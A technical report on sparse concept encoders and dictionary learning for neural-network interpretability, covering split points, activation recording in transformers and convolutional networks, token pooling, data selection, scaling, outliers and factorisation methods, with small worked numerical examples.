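# Sparse concept encoders: fitting them to a network's activations and choosing the layer to explain

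## What a concept encoder is and where it sits in a network

A concept encoder is a function that converts the numbers passing through one chosen place in a trained neural network into a short list of active concepts, each with a strength. Researchers use it in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In an image classifier, a concept might be the texture of lemon peel; in a language model, it might be Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The encoder is separate from the network, and researchers fit it to numbers recorded from the trained network without changing the network itself. The fitting doesn't guarantee that the concepts will mean anything to a person.

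### Cutting the network in two

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned constants and applies a non-linear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is the input to the next layer. An image classifier takes pixels as input and outputs one score per class. A language model takes tokens (words or pieces of words), carries one vector per token through its layers and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing that vector.

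Cut the chain at some point and the network f falls into a first part h and a second part g, with

f(x) = g(h(x)).

The split point is where the network is cut, and the vector a = h(x) is the activation there. The notation follows *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023). The paper that introduced CRAFT, a method described below, swaps g and h.

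Splitting the network in two does not change its computation. If a holds the network's whole state at that depth, the second part receives all its information about the input through a, so explaining a explains everything the input can still contribute to the output. An activation taken from inside a transformer layer is only part of that state, because the residual stream carries information past it.

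### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

A concept model is an encoder and a decoder fitted together on activations from one split point. The encoder turns an activation a, with p numbers in it, into a vector z of k concept strengths. The decoder turns z back into an approximate activation, usually a weighted sum:

â = z1·v1 + z2·v2 + … + zk·vk,

sometimes with a constant vector added. Each vi is a direction in activation space. Together the directions make up the dictionary, and each one is an atom of it. Whatever the decoder fails to recover, a − â, is the reconstruction error. Most concept models aim for a sparse z, with few entries different from zero. The idea behind this, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain it, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few.

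A two-dimensional case, called the two-atom example below, shows all the parts. Suppose the dictionary holds v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8), and some input produces the activation a = (2.2, 1.6). The code z = (1, 2) reconstructs a with zero error, since 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Suppose also that the rest of the network is linear, with y = g(a) = 1·a1 + 0.5·a2, so the output is 2.2 + 0.8 = 3.

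Because the atoms overlap (v1·v2 = 0.6), the dot product of a with each atom includes a contribution from the other concept. The dot products are 2.2 for v1 and 2.6 for v2, while the correct strengths are 1 and 2, so the encoder has to correct for the overlap. With two atoms in two dimensions, only one code fits, but with a third atom, infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation, and choosing among them requires a preference for sparse codes.

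Peng and colleagues reserve "concept" for a quality that a person can describe in words, and use "feature" for the number that a network or an encoder computes. Much of the work on language models uses "feature" in the same way. In this report, a concept is one dimension of the code together with its atom, and whether anyone can understand it has to be tested.

### Why not read the neurons directly?

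A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation. The simplest concept model would treat each neuron as a concept, which requires no fitting. Researchers turned away from this because many neurons appeared to be "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 or so neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this figure as its example of the problem. The two-atom example has the same problem on a small scale. Its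 first neuron has an activation of 2.2, of which 1 comes from the first concept and 1.2 from the second, and we cannot recover those two amounts from the total alone.

The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives this from the pigeonhole principle and illustrates it with three colours that must share two dimensions.

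A network that stores more features than it has neurons must make some of them share, but it could instead store fewer features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested which happens in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated vectors of 20 artificial features, each equal to zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. A matrix W compressed each vector x into about five dimensions, and the network then tried to recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with errors on more important features counted more heavily. When the features were almost always active, the network kept the most important ones, about as many as it had dimensions, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and then in other arrangements. The same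 model without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity. Overlap causes little error when two features are seldom active together, and a negative constant b followed by a ReLU removes the small false outputs that remain. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from these models to real networks.

Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token perfectly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron has the lower loss, which was one reason the team stopped trying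 to train networks with clean neurons and decomposed ordinary networks instead.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the case against neurons as units of explanation, which he had helped build. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. The Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that his figure for GPT-2 XL has gone from 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 to about 70% of a random sample of 500 having one main meaning.

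These percentages measure different things. The 1.7% matches the 5,203 neurons whose automatic explanations passed a variance threshold, whereas the newer figures count neurons that seem to have a main meaning, even if they also have offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports Cammarata with separate evidence. It found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that apply a non-linear function to each coordinate separately) are as sparse a basis as the codes of sparse autoencoders, the most common concept models for language.

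So plain neurons are a serious baseline, at least in the parts of a network that have them. Elhage and colleagues use the word only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a ReLU to each. Word embeddings have no such coordinates. Multiplying them by any invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next layer's weights gives an identical model with different axes. In principle, much the same holds for the residual stream, so researchers have to find the meaningful directions there regardless of who is right about neurons.

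### The method in four steps

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreto*, describe an open-source library for explaining language models and set out the procedure that most methods of this family share:

1. Split the network into h and g, run a dataset through h and store the activations.
2. Fit a concept model to the stored activations.
3. Interpret each concept by giving it a label, for example by collecting the inputs that activate it most and having a language model describe what they share.
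4. Score each concept by estimating how much it contributes to the network's predictions.

Poché and colleagues' demonstration of the first three steps runs in under three minutes on a consumer graphics card. It splits Qwen3-0.6B at layer 5, takes activations from 100 news articles, fits 20 concepts with a variant of matrix factorisation and uses GPT-4.1-nano to label them. The first ten labels include "Market Focus" and "Acronym Prefixes", but also "Proper Noun Indicators", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which are hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be vague and redundant and that they depend heavily on the prompt. They also acknowledge that a concept that makes no sense may come from a bad network, a bad concept model or a bad label, and that no method exists for finding out which. This is a good reason to test the fit before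 working on labels.

Concept scores can help find problems that highlighting important words misses. Suppose a practitioner is debugging a classifier of emotions in text. The highlighted words look like plausible explanations, but the predictions are often wrong. The concept scores suggest that the classifier has trouble telling "fear" from "sadness", and further checks uncover data sources that number the classes differently.

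### Two attribution questions

An attribution is a score for how much one quantity contributes to another. Because a concept sits in the middle of the network, attributions can explain both why it is active on a given input and how its activity affects the output. Poché and colleagues tie both to understanding, because a user who can predict the concept strengths from the input, and then predict the output from those strengths, can simulate the model.

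Concept-to-output attribution starts from z and runs forwards, through the decoder and then g. Fel and colleagues feed the reconstruction into the second part of the network, y = g(â), and study how y varies with z. For a method that uses gradients, the chain rule gives

∂y/∂zi = ∇g(â) · vi.

The derivative of any weighted-sum decoder with respect to zi is the atom vi, so it is always available. The encoder is used only at the start, to compute the value of z.

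Input-to-concept attribution asks how zi depends on the pixels or tokens, and the path runs through h and then the encoder:

∂zi/∂x = (∂zi/∂a) · (∂a/∂x).

This requires the encoder's own derivative, and not every encoder has a usable one. A method that masks parts of the input and recomputes z does not need this derivative, but it takes many more runs.

Interpreto's API documentation includes a function for the gradient from concepts to output, but Poché and colleagues list attribution from inputs to concepts among the features still to be built.

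### From labelled examples to dictionary learning

Early work was mostly on images, and Fel and colleagues describe its history as a gradual removal of human labour. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, "testing with concept activation vectors". A person collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, and random counterexamples. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. The derivative of a class score along that direction measures how much the score depends on the concept. TCAV has no encoder in the sense used here, and a person has to think of every concept and find pictures of it.

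ACE (2019) dropped the labelling. It cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, clusters the segments' activations and takes each cluster's centre as a concept. The cutting may introduce its own biases. ICE (2021) replaced clustering with matrix factorisation, applied where the network still has a separate activation for each image position, so its concepts have a location. CRAFT (2023) factorises after the network has averaged over positions, so its concepts have no location. It ranks them by how much of the output's variance they account for, including variance from interactions between concepts.

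Sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that learn the encoder and decoder together, extended the approach to language models at a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues fitted theirs to 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. They had also tried several classical algorithms, but they preferred the autoencoder partly because it can handle huge datasets. They also worried that a more sophisticated algorithm might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access.

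Fel and colleagues argued in 2023 that the unsupervised methods all solve one problem, known in signal processing as dictionary learning. Let A be a matrix whose rows are n activations, Z a matrix whose rows are their codes (Fel and colleagues write U), and V a matrix whose columns are the atoms. Every method minimises ‖A − ZVᵀ‖² over Z and V, and the methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and V.

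| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering (ACE) | Each code has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | No activation can combine two concepts |
| Principal component analysis | Atoms are perpendicular, with length 1 | Best reconstruction, but dense codes with positive and negative entries |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative entries in Z or V | Concepts only add up, and codes are moderately sparse |
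| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes each code, with at most K non-zero entries | Sparse codes, even with a very large dictionary |

In the two-atom example, the constraints rule out two of the methods. Principal component analysis cannot return the dictionary because v1 and v2 are not perpendicular, and k-means cannot return the code (1, 2). Factorisation and the autoencoder could both, in principle, find the dictionary and the code, but only the autoencoder makes the encoder an explicit neural network. Factorisation gives codes only for the activations it was fitted on, so each new activation requires a new optimisation, which causes problems when taking derivatives.

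Unlike TCAV, all these methods have the disadvantage that the user cannot choose the concept. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's codes did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. This is not very surprising, since the encoder computes the code from the activation and cannot add information to it. They conclude that sparse autoencoders are weaker tools for acting on a known concept than for discovering concepts nobody had thought to specify. Someone who already knows which concept matters and has labelled examples of it may be better off with a linear classifier like the one TCAV uses.

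## Recording activations at a split point

The concepts a fit produces depend heavily on the activations used. Before fitting, researchers choose which vector to copy out of the network, what to treat as one data point, which inputs to run and how to rescale the numbers. Copying the vector is easy because deep learning software lets a user attach a hook, a small function that saves the output of a chosen part of the network each time that part runs. Many hooks can record during the same pass. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes collecting activations at ten points of a clinical model at once.

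### Where to record in a transformer block

A transformer layer, or block, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. Each part reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. If r is a token's residual vector before the block, o the attention output and m the MLP output, then

r′ = r + o, and r″ = r′ + m.

The three natural places to record are therefore o, m and r″. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers all three with more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) uses the same sites for Gemma 3.

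The residual stream holds the sum of the token's embedding and every output added so far, so a concept found there may come from a much earlier layer. It is the only one of the three sites where f(x) = g(h(x)) holds exactly, provided that a includes the vectors of all the tokens. This makes it a better site than the MLP output for explaining everything the later layers receive. A concept found in the MLP output m is part of that MLP's own output, so m is better for working out where the network computes something.

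Reconstruction errors also affect the model's predictions more at some sites than at others. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. Its predictions consistently worsened more for the residual stream, although the autoencoders missed about the same share of variance at all three sites. They conjecture that this is because one layer's output is only a small part of the residual stream. If m is a tenth as long as r″, a 20% error in m is only a 2% error in r″, whereas a 20% error in r″ reaches every later layer at full size.

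The name "attention output" covers two different vectors. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and a matrix W_O combines their outputs into the vector o. Lieberum and colleagues record the heads' outputs, joined end to end, before W_O. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, study o itself, after W_O, and find it surprisingly flat. They measure this with the effective rank. Take the singular values σ1, σ2, … of the centred activation matrix (how far the data spread along each of their main directions), divide each by the total to get p1, p2, …, and compute

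effective rank = exp(−Σ pk ln pk).

The effective rank is d if the data spread equally in all d directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. Across several model families, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of the model's performance, while the MLP output and the residual stream each needed more than 95% of their dimensions.

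This matters for fitting because a randomly chosen starting direction may lie mostly outside the space the data occupy. Sites with a lower effective rank had more dead concepts, which are dictionary entries that never activate. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low effective rank to W_O, so recording before that matrix should help somewhat. They instead keep the same site and initialise the dictionary within the space the data occupy. In a dictionary of a million concepts, this initialisation and a different optimiser together cut the share of dead concepts from 87% to below 1%.

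"MLP activation" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to the MLP's hidden layer or its output. An MLP expands its input into a wide hidden layer, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down. In EuroBERT-210m, a small text model, the hidden layer has 3,072 numbers and the output has 768. Only the hidden layer has neurons in the strict sense. Arora and colleagues found that accounting for a behaviour in Gemma 2 2B took about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than coordinates of the MLP output. Recording the output therefore loses the best version of the plain-neuron baseline, and comparing fitted concepts with "neurons" at that site will make the concepts look better than they would against hidden neurons.

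### Feature maps and pooling in a convolutional network

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each position. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the last grid is 7 by 7 and each vector has 2,048 numbers, so recording there gives 49 activations per image. The network then applies global average pooling, which replaces the 49 vectors with their mean. Recording after that step gives one activation per image.

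A mean does not depend on the order of the values averaged, so if the network responds to grass the same way everywhere, moving the grass from the bottom of the picture to the top leaves the pooled activation unchanged. In the two-atom example, suppose one position contains only the first concept, with activation 1·v1 = (1, 0), and another contains only the second, with activation 2·v2 = (1.2, 1.6). Their mean is (1.1, 0.8), which has the code (0.5, 1). Swapping the two positions gives the same mean and therefore the same code, so the code shows that both concepts are present but not where they are.

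In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) treat this as an advantage. They object that ICE, which factorises unpooled activations, finds one concept for grass at the bottom of an image and another for grass at the top. This should depend on how the matrix is laid out. If the whole grid becomes one row, grass at the top and grass at the bottom occupy different columns and need different atoms, but if every position has its own row, one atom can cover both unless the network represents them differently.

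Mean-pooling activations over a whole photograph blends everything in it. CRAFT avoids much of this by cutting random crops from the images, enlarging each to the network's input size and pooling within the crop, so that each crop gives one data point. ACE had filled the area around each segment with a constant value, which can produce activations that no natural image would. Fel and colleagues argue that plain rectangular crops are safer because modern training procedures already include many cropped images.

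### What counts as one data point in a text

For n texts of l tokens each, a hook returns a block of n × l × d numbers, where d is the length of one activation. Fitting requires a table with d columns, so someone must decide what a row is. The documentation of Interpreto's *ModelWithSplitPoints* offers six choices:

| Unit | What one row holds | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | One token | Kept, including padding |
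| Token (the default) | One token | Removed |
| Word | The tokens of one word, combined | Removed |
| Sentence | The tokens of one sentence, combined | Removed |
| Sample | All the tokens of one text, combined | Removed |
| Classification token | The first token of one text | Only this one kept |

Special tokens are markers that the software adds to a text, for example to show where it begins or to pad short texts to a common length. The classification token is one of them. In BERT-family classifiers, the class scores depend on the final vector at that token, so Poché and colleagues recommend using it for classification. They recommend ordinary tokens for text generation.

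The recommendation suits a split point close to the output, but a single vector per text cannot show which words activated a concept. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead records every token in a classifier of news topics, fits 6,144 concepts, and ranks them by measures such as the classifier's errors on the texts that activate them. However, a concept at an ordinary token affects the predicted class only if later attention layers carry it to the classification token, so a clear and frequent concept may have no influence.

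Larger units of text give coarser concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses 480 million embeddings, one for each section of text, and interprets the resulting concepts as topics. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) represents a sentence by the final hidden state at its full stop. This works because each token in such a model can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the full stop is the first position with access to the whole sentence.

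Combining tokens by a formula can produce a vector that matches none of them. Interpreto offers the sum, the mean (its default), the maximum of each coordinate, and a "signed maximum", which takes the number with the largest absolute value in each coordinate and keeps its sign. In Interpreto's example, the signed maximum of (−1, 0, 1, 2) and (−3, 1, −2, 0) is (−3, 1, −2, 2), which takes its first three coordinates from the second token and its last from the first.

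Suppose the two activations from the pooling example, (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), belong to two tokens of one word. Their sum is (2.2, 1.6), with the code (1, 2), and their mean has the code (0.5, 1), so both concepts remain in each. The maximum of each coordinate gives (1.2, 1.6), which is 2·v2 and has the code (0, 2). The first concept is lost, even though it was the only one in the first token. The sum and the mean are linear, so they turn weighted sums of atoms into another weighted sum of the same atoms. The maximum is not linear, so there is little reason to use it before fitting a model that assumes weighted sums.

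The documentation for Interpreto's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* strongly recommends using the same unit for attribution as for fitting. It gives no reason, but the example suggests one. Suppose an encoder fitted on single tokens treats a concept as active only when its strength exceeds 0.8. Both concepts are active on their own tokens, with strengths 1 and 2. On the mean of the two tokens, the strengths fall to 0.5 and 1, so the first concept becomes inactive even though the text is the same. Summing the tokens can instead activate concepts that were inactive on every single token, because strengths grow with the number of tokens.

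Reconstructions of whole words are also difficult to pass back into the network. The second part, g, needs one vector per token, but a word's reconstruction supplies only one vector for several tokens. Interpreto's code can expand that vector to fill the missing positions, but this loses the differences between the tokens. Users can easily create this mismatch by accident, because the library's own example fits an autoencoder on words, while its function for concept-to-output gradients works on tokens by default.

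### Which inputs to run

For a classifier, the first decision is whether to fit one dictionary to all classes or a separate one to each. A shared dictionary lets the user compare classes, since the same concept can count for one class and against another. A dictionary fitted to a single class can use all its atoms for distinctions within that class. Interpreto supports both, and can return the predicted class with each activation so that the user can sort the activations by class afterwards.

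The inputs for a single-class dictionary can be those that people labelled with the class or those that the network assigned to it. Fel and colleagues choose the second, because they aim to understand the network rather than the labellers. In their opening example, a ResNet50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributes the mistake mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in pictures of people shovelling. Selecting by the true label would exclude mistakes like this from the shovel set and include pictures of shovels that the network classified as something else. Selecting only correctly classified pictures would be worse, because it would remove the failures that most need explaining.

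For language models, the choice is between general text and text that resembles the task of interest. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) fitted autoencoders to Gemma 2 using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope's, which were trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text. The medical autoencoders explained 15–20% more of the variance. Their concepts included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while the examples from Gemma Scope included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The comparison used medical text, which should favour the medical autoencoders. It shows that a specialised autoencoder can outperform a general one in its own domain with far less data, but not how much worse it does on other text.

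*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) ran a smaller test of how well autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2 represent words with several meanings. Autoencoders fitted on general text had higher recall at every dictionary size, while those fitted on text from the test's own domain had higher precision.

Missing concepts can be more serious than low scores. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues, in which autoencoders fitted on a model's pretraining text failed to represent its refusal of requests, while those fitted on chats did represent it. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues start with an autoencoder fitted on pretraining text and continue fitting it on conversations, which pair user messages from public collections with replies from the Gemma model under study. They note earlier evidence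 that most concepts carry over from a pretrained model to its chat version. The two findings are compatible, since refusal may be among the few concepts that do not carry over, though it may be the one that matters to a safety researcher.

The amount of data also affects reconstruction and concepts differently. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) fitted four kinds of autoencoder to three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations. At the smaller sizes, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million reference, but the concepts still differed. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the concepts learned from 5 million activations had a strict one-to-one match in the reference, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

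The low match at 50 million may not come entirely from the missing data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that autoencoders with 131,000 concepts for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. The models and matching rules differ, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who wants to show that a dataset changed the concepts should first refit on the same dataset with a new random seed and count how many change anyway.

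Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations to keep. Random sampling preserves how often each kind of activation occurs. Farthest-point sampling favours variety by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random samples gave better reconstruction, most clearly when data were scarce. Farthest-point samples gave concepts with better automatic descriptions in 79% of matched comparisons, but they also skewed the data towards unusually large activations.

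All of this favours inputs that contain the behaviour to be explained. For a narrow question, such as how a classifier handles its own task, task text seems better if the dictionary doesn't need to work elsewhere. A dictionary meant for many uses needs general text, plus conversations if the model is a chatbot.

### Scale, mean and outliers

Activations from different layers and sites can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. This disturbs any method that balances reconstruction against sparsity. If the activations are ten times larger, the squared error is a hundred times larger, while the number of active concepts stays the same, so a sparsity penalty that worked at one site has almost no effect at another. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations from a site by one fixed number,

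s = √(mean of ‖a‖²),

which makes the mean squared length equal to 1. After fitting, they fold s into the encoder and decoder, so the finished concept model accepts raw activations. Dividing by a single number keeps every direction and all the differences in length between tokens. Rescaling each activation separately would not.

Centring means subtracting the mean activation μ. Practice has been inconsistent, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain when it is necessary. An autoencoder's encoder first takes the dot product of the activation with a weight vector wi for each concept, and this splits into two terms:

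wi·a = wi·μ + wi·(a − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, so only the second carries information. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A weight of +0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the result and makes the concept active on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10 and leaves the concept inactive on every input before training starts.

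The share of concepts that are dead at the start depends on the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For an encoder that sets negative values to zero, tested on 100,000 activations, Simon and colleagues derive a share of about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 this is one concept in 100,000. At γ = 8, roughly the value for a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, it is about 30%, and encoders that keep only the K strongest concepts have many more dead concepts. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlations between γ and the actual death rate were 0.82 and 0.89 for the two kinds of encoder.

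Centring cut the initial death rate from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. It changed little for the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. Centring alone failed for the genomic model Evo1, in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Evo1 also needed whitening, which equalises the variance across directions. In practice, Simon and colleagues set the autoencoder's starting bias to the activations' centre instead of subtracting the centre from the activations, which has the same effect.

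Centring handles coordinates that are large on every token, but other outliers are large on only a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes "massive activations" as a small number of extreme, nearly constant coordinates that occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they tend to appear at attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that receive a great deal of attention.

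A few such tokens can dominate a fit. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation 100 times as long as the rest. Its squared length is 10,000 times as large, which raises the mean squared length from 1 to about 11. The scaling factor s then shrinks the ordinary activations by a factor of 3.3, and the squared error still depends mostly on the outliers.

Lieberum and colleagues therefore discard activations at the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sequence, and at padding. Those marker tokens should stay in the input, however. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that removing the beginning-of-sequence token eliminates massive activations in three Gemma models but makes every Gemma model tested worse at predicting text, so activations recorded without it would come from a network in an unusual state. Discarding special tokens may not be enough. *Mitigating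 Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations in the middle of sequences, at tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the first token's. A limit on activation length also catches these. When measuring rank, Wang and colleagues drop any activation whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

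Non-negative matrix factorisation requires activations that are at least zero, because non-negative codes and atoms cannot add up to a negative activation. CRAFT assumes this condition, which holds directly after a ReLU and is preserved by average pooling. It does not hold for a transformer's residual stream or an MLP's output, which normally contain both positive and negative numbers. Centring also breaks it, since subtracting the mean from non-negative numbers makes some of them negative. Factorising such activations requires a variant that allows negative entries in the atoms, like the semi-non-negative factorisation in Poché and colleagues' demonstration.

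### Shuffling and storage

Neighbouring tokens come from the same text and have related activations. Autoencoders learn from small batches, and a batch drawn from a single article would pull the dictionary towards that article's subject, so researchers usually shuffle the activations. Interpreto does this by default when it fits an autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle within groups of about a million activations. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would not help much but did not check this systematically. A factorisation that uses the whole matrix at once doesn't need shuffling, because its error is a sum over rows and doesn't depend on their order.

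Small projects can keep everything in memory. The notebook Interpreto's *Examples of how to build concept-based explanations* runs the training set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews through EuroBERT-210m and records the MLP output of layer 10, with one row per word. The result is a table of 187,890 rows and 768 columns. At four bytes per number, it takes

187,890 × 768 × 4 = 577,198,080 bytes,

or about 577 MB. The MLP's hidden layer, with 3,072 numbers per word, would take four times as much, about 2.3 GB.

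A large suite of autoencoders needs far more storage. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, roughly 190,000 times as much as the film reviews, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in total. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. The disks must also be fast, because a single autoencoder for this model can use more than a gibibyte of activations per second.

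The alternative is to use activations as the network produces them, without saving them. Ghosh and colleagues do this with a buffer in memory, which they refill from new text during training. O'Neill and colleagues use a buffer that holds about 30,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each (about 31 million activations) and refill it when it is half empty. This approach suits a single fit with settings chosen in advance. Saving activations is worthwhile when researchers expect to refit many times on the same ones, for instance to compare several levels of sparsity.

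## Fitting concepts by factorising the activations

To factorise the recorded activations A is to solve the dictionary-learning problem directly, by choosing the codes Z and the dictionary V together to minimise the squared error

‖A − ZVᵀ‖²,

which is the sum of ‖a − Vz‖² over all n activations.

This objective cannot determine the concepts by itself. Multiplying Z by any invertible k × k matrix and undoing the multiplication in V changes every concept but leaves the product the same. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, call this non-identifiability. The constraints on Z and V therefore determine which concepts come out.

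| Method | Codes | Atoms | Zeros in the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1, otherwise 0 | Free | All but one |
| PCA and SVD | Free | Perpendicular | Almost none |
| ICA | As independent as possible | Free, but at most p of them | Almost none |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | Some, often many |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Free | Few, unless a penalty adds them |
| Convex NMF | Non-negative | Weighted averages of activations | Many |

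The squared error also doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect the network's output. In the two-atom example, where the output is y = a1 + 0.5·a2, the reconstruction errors (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.2) have the same squared error, but the first leaves y unchanged and the second changes it by 0.2. *FACE* (2025) therefore modifies the objective so that the codes preserve the classifier's predictions as well as the activations.

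### Clusters and perpendicular directions

k-means assigns each activation to its nearest atom, moves each atom to the mean of its activations, and repeats. The atoms end up at the centres of clusters. Every reconstruction is one of these centres, so it stays close to real activations, which Fel and colleagues consider the method's main benefit.

If the centroids are v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8), the activation a = (2.2, 1.6) lies 2.0 from v1 and about 1.79 from v2, so k-means picks concept 2 alone. The code loses concept 1 and the strength of concept 2, which is 2. The reconstruction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an output of 1 instead of 3. More centroids would help, but k-means would need a separate one for every common combination of concepts.

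Principal component analysis (PCA) centres the data and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does much the same on the uncentred data. For either method, no other k directions reconstruct the data it was fitted to with a smaller squared error than the first k it finds. Encoding is also easy, because the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, so each strength is a dot product.

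The perpendicular directions that PCA finds need not be concepts. If the two concepts in the example vary independently and by equal amounts, PCA returns the directions of v1 + v2 and v1 − v2, which are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). An activation that contains only concept 1 has dot products of 0.89 and 0.45 with these, so both components are active. The codes are generally dense, because a dot product is zero only if the activation is perpendicular to the atom.

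Centring causes another problem when the data come from a single class. If every picture of a dog activates a dog-head concept to the same degree, that concept contributes nothing to the variance, and PCA may miss it. Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA can reconstruct negative activations after a ReLU, where activations cannot be negative.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate concepts whose directions overlap. It first centres and whitens the data, so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening also makes the images of v1 and v2 perpendicular, so ICA only has to find a rotation. Variance cannot identify this rotation because it is now the same everywhere, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data least resemble a Gaussian bell curve. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to be closer to a bell curve than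 the quantities themselves, so these directions are good candidates for single concepts.

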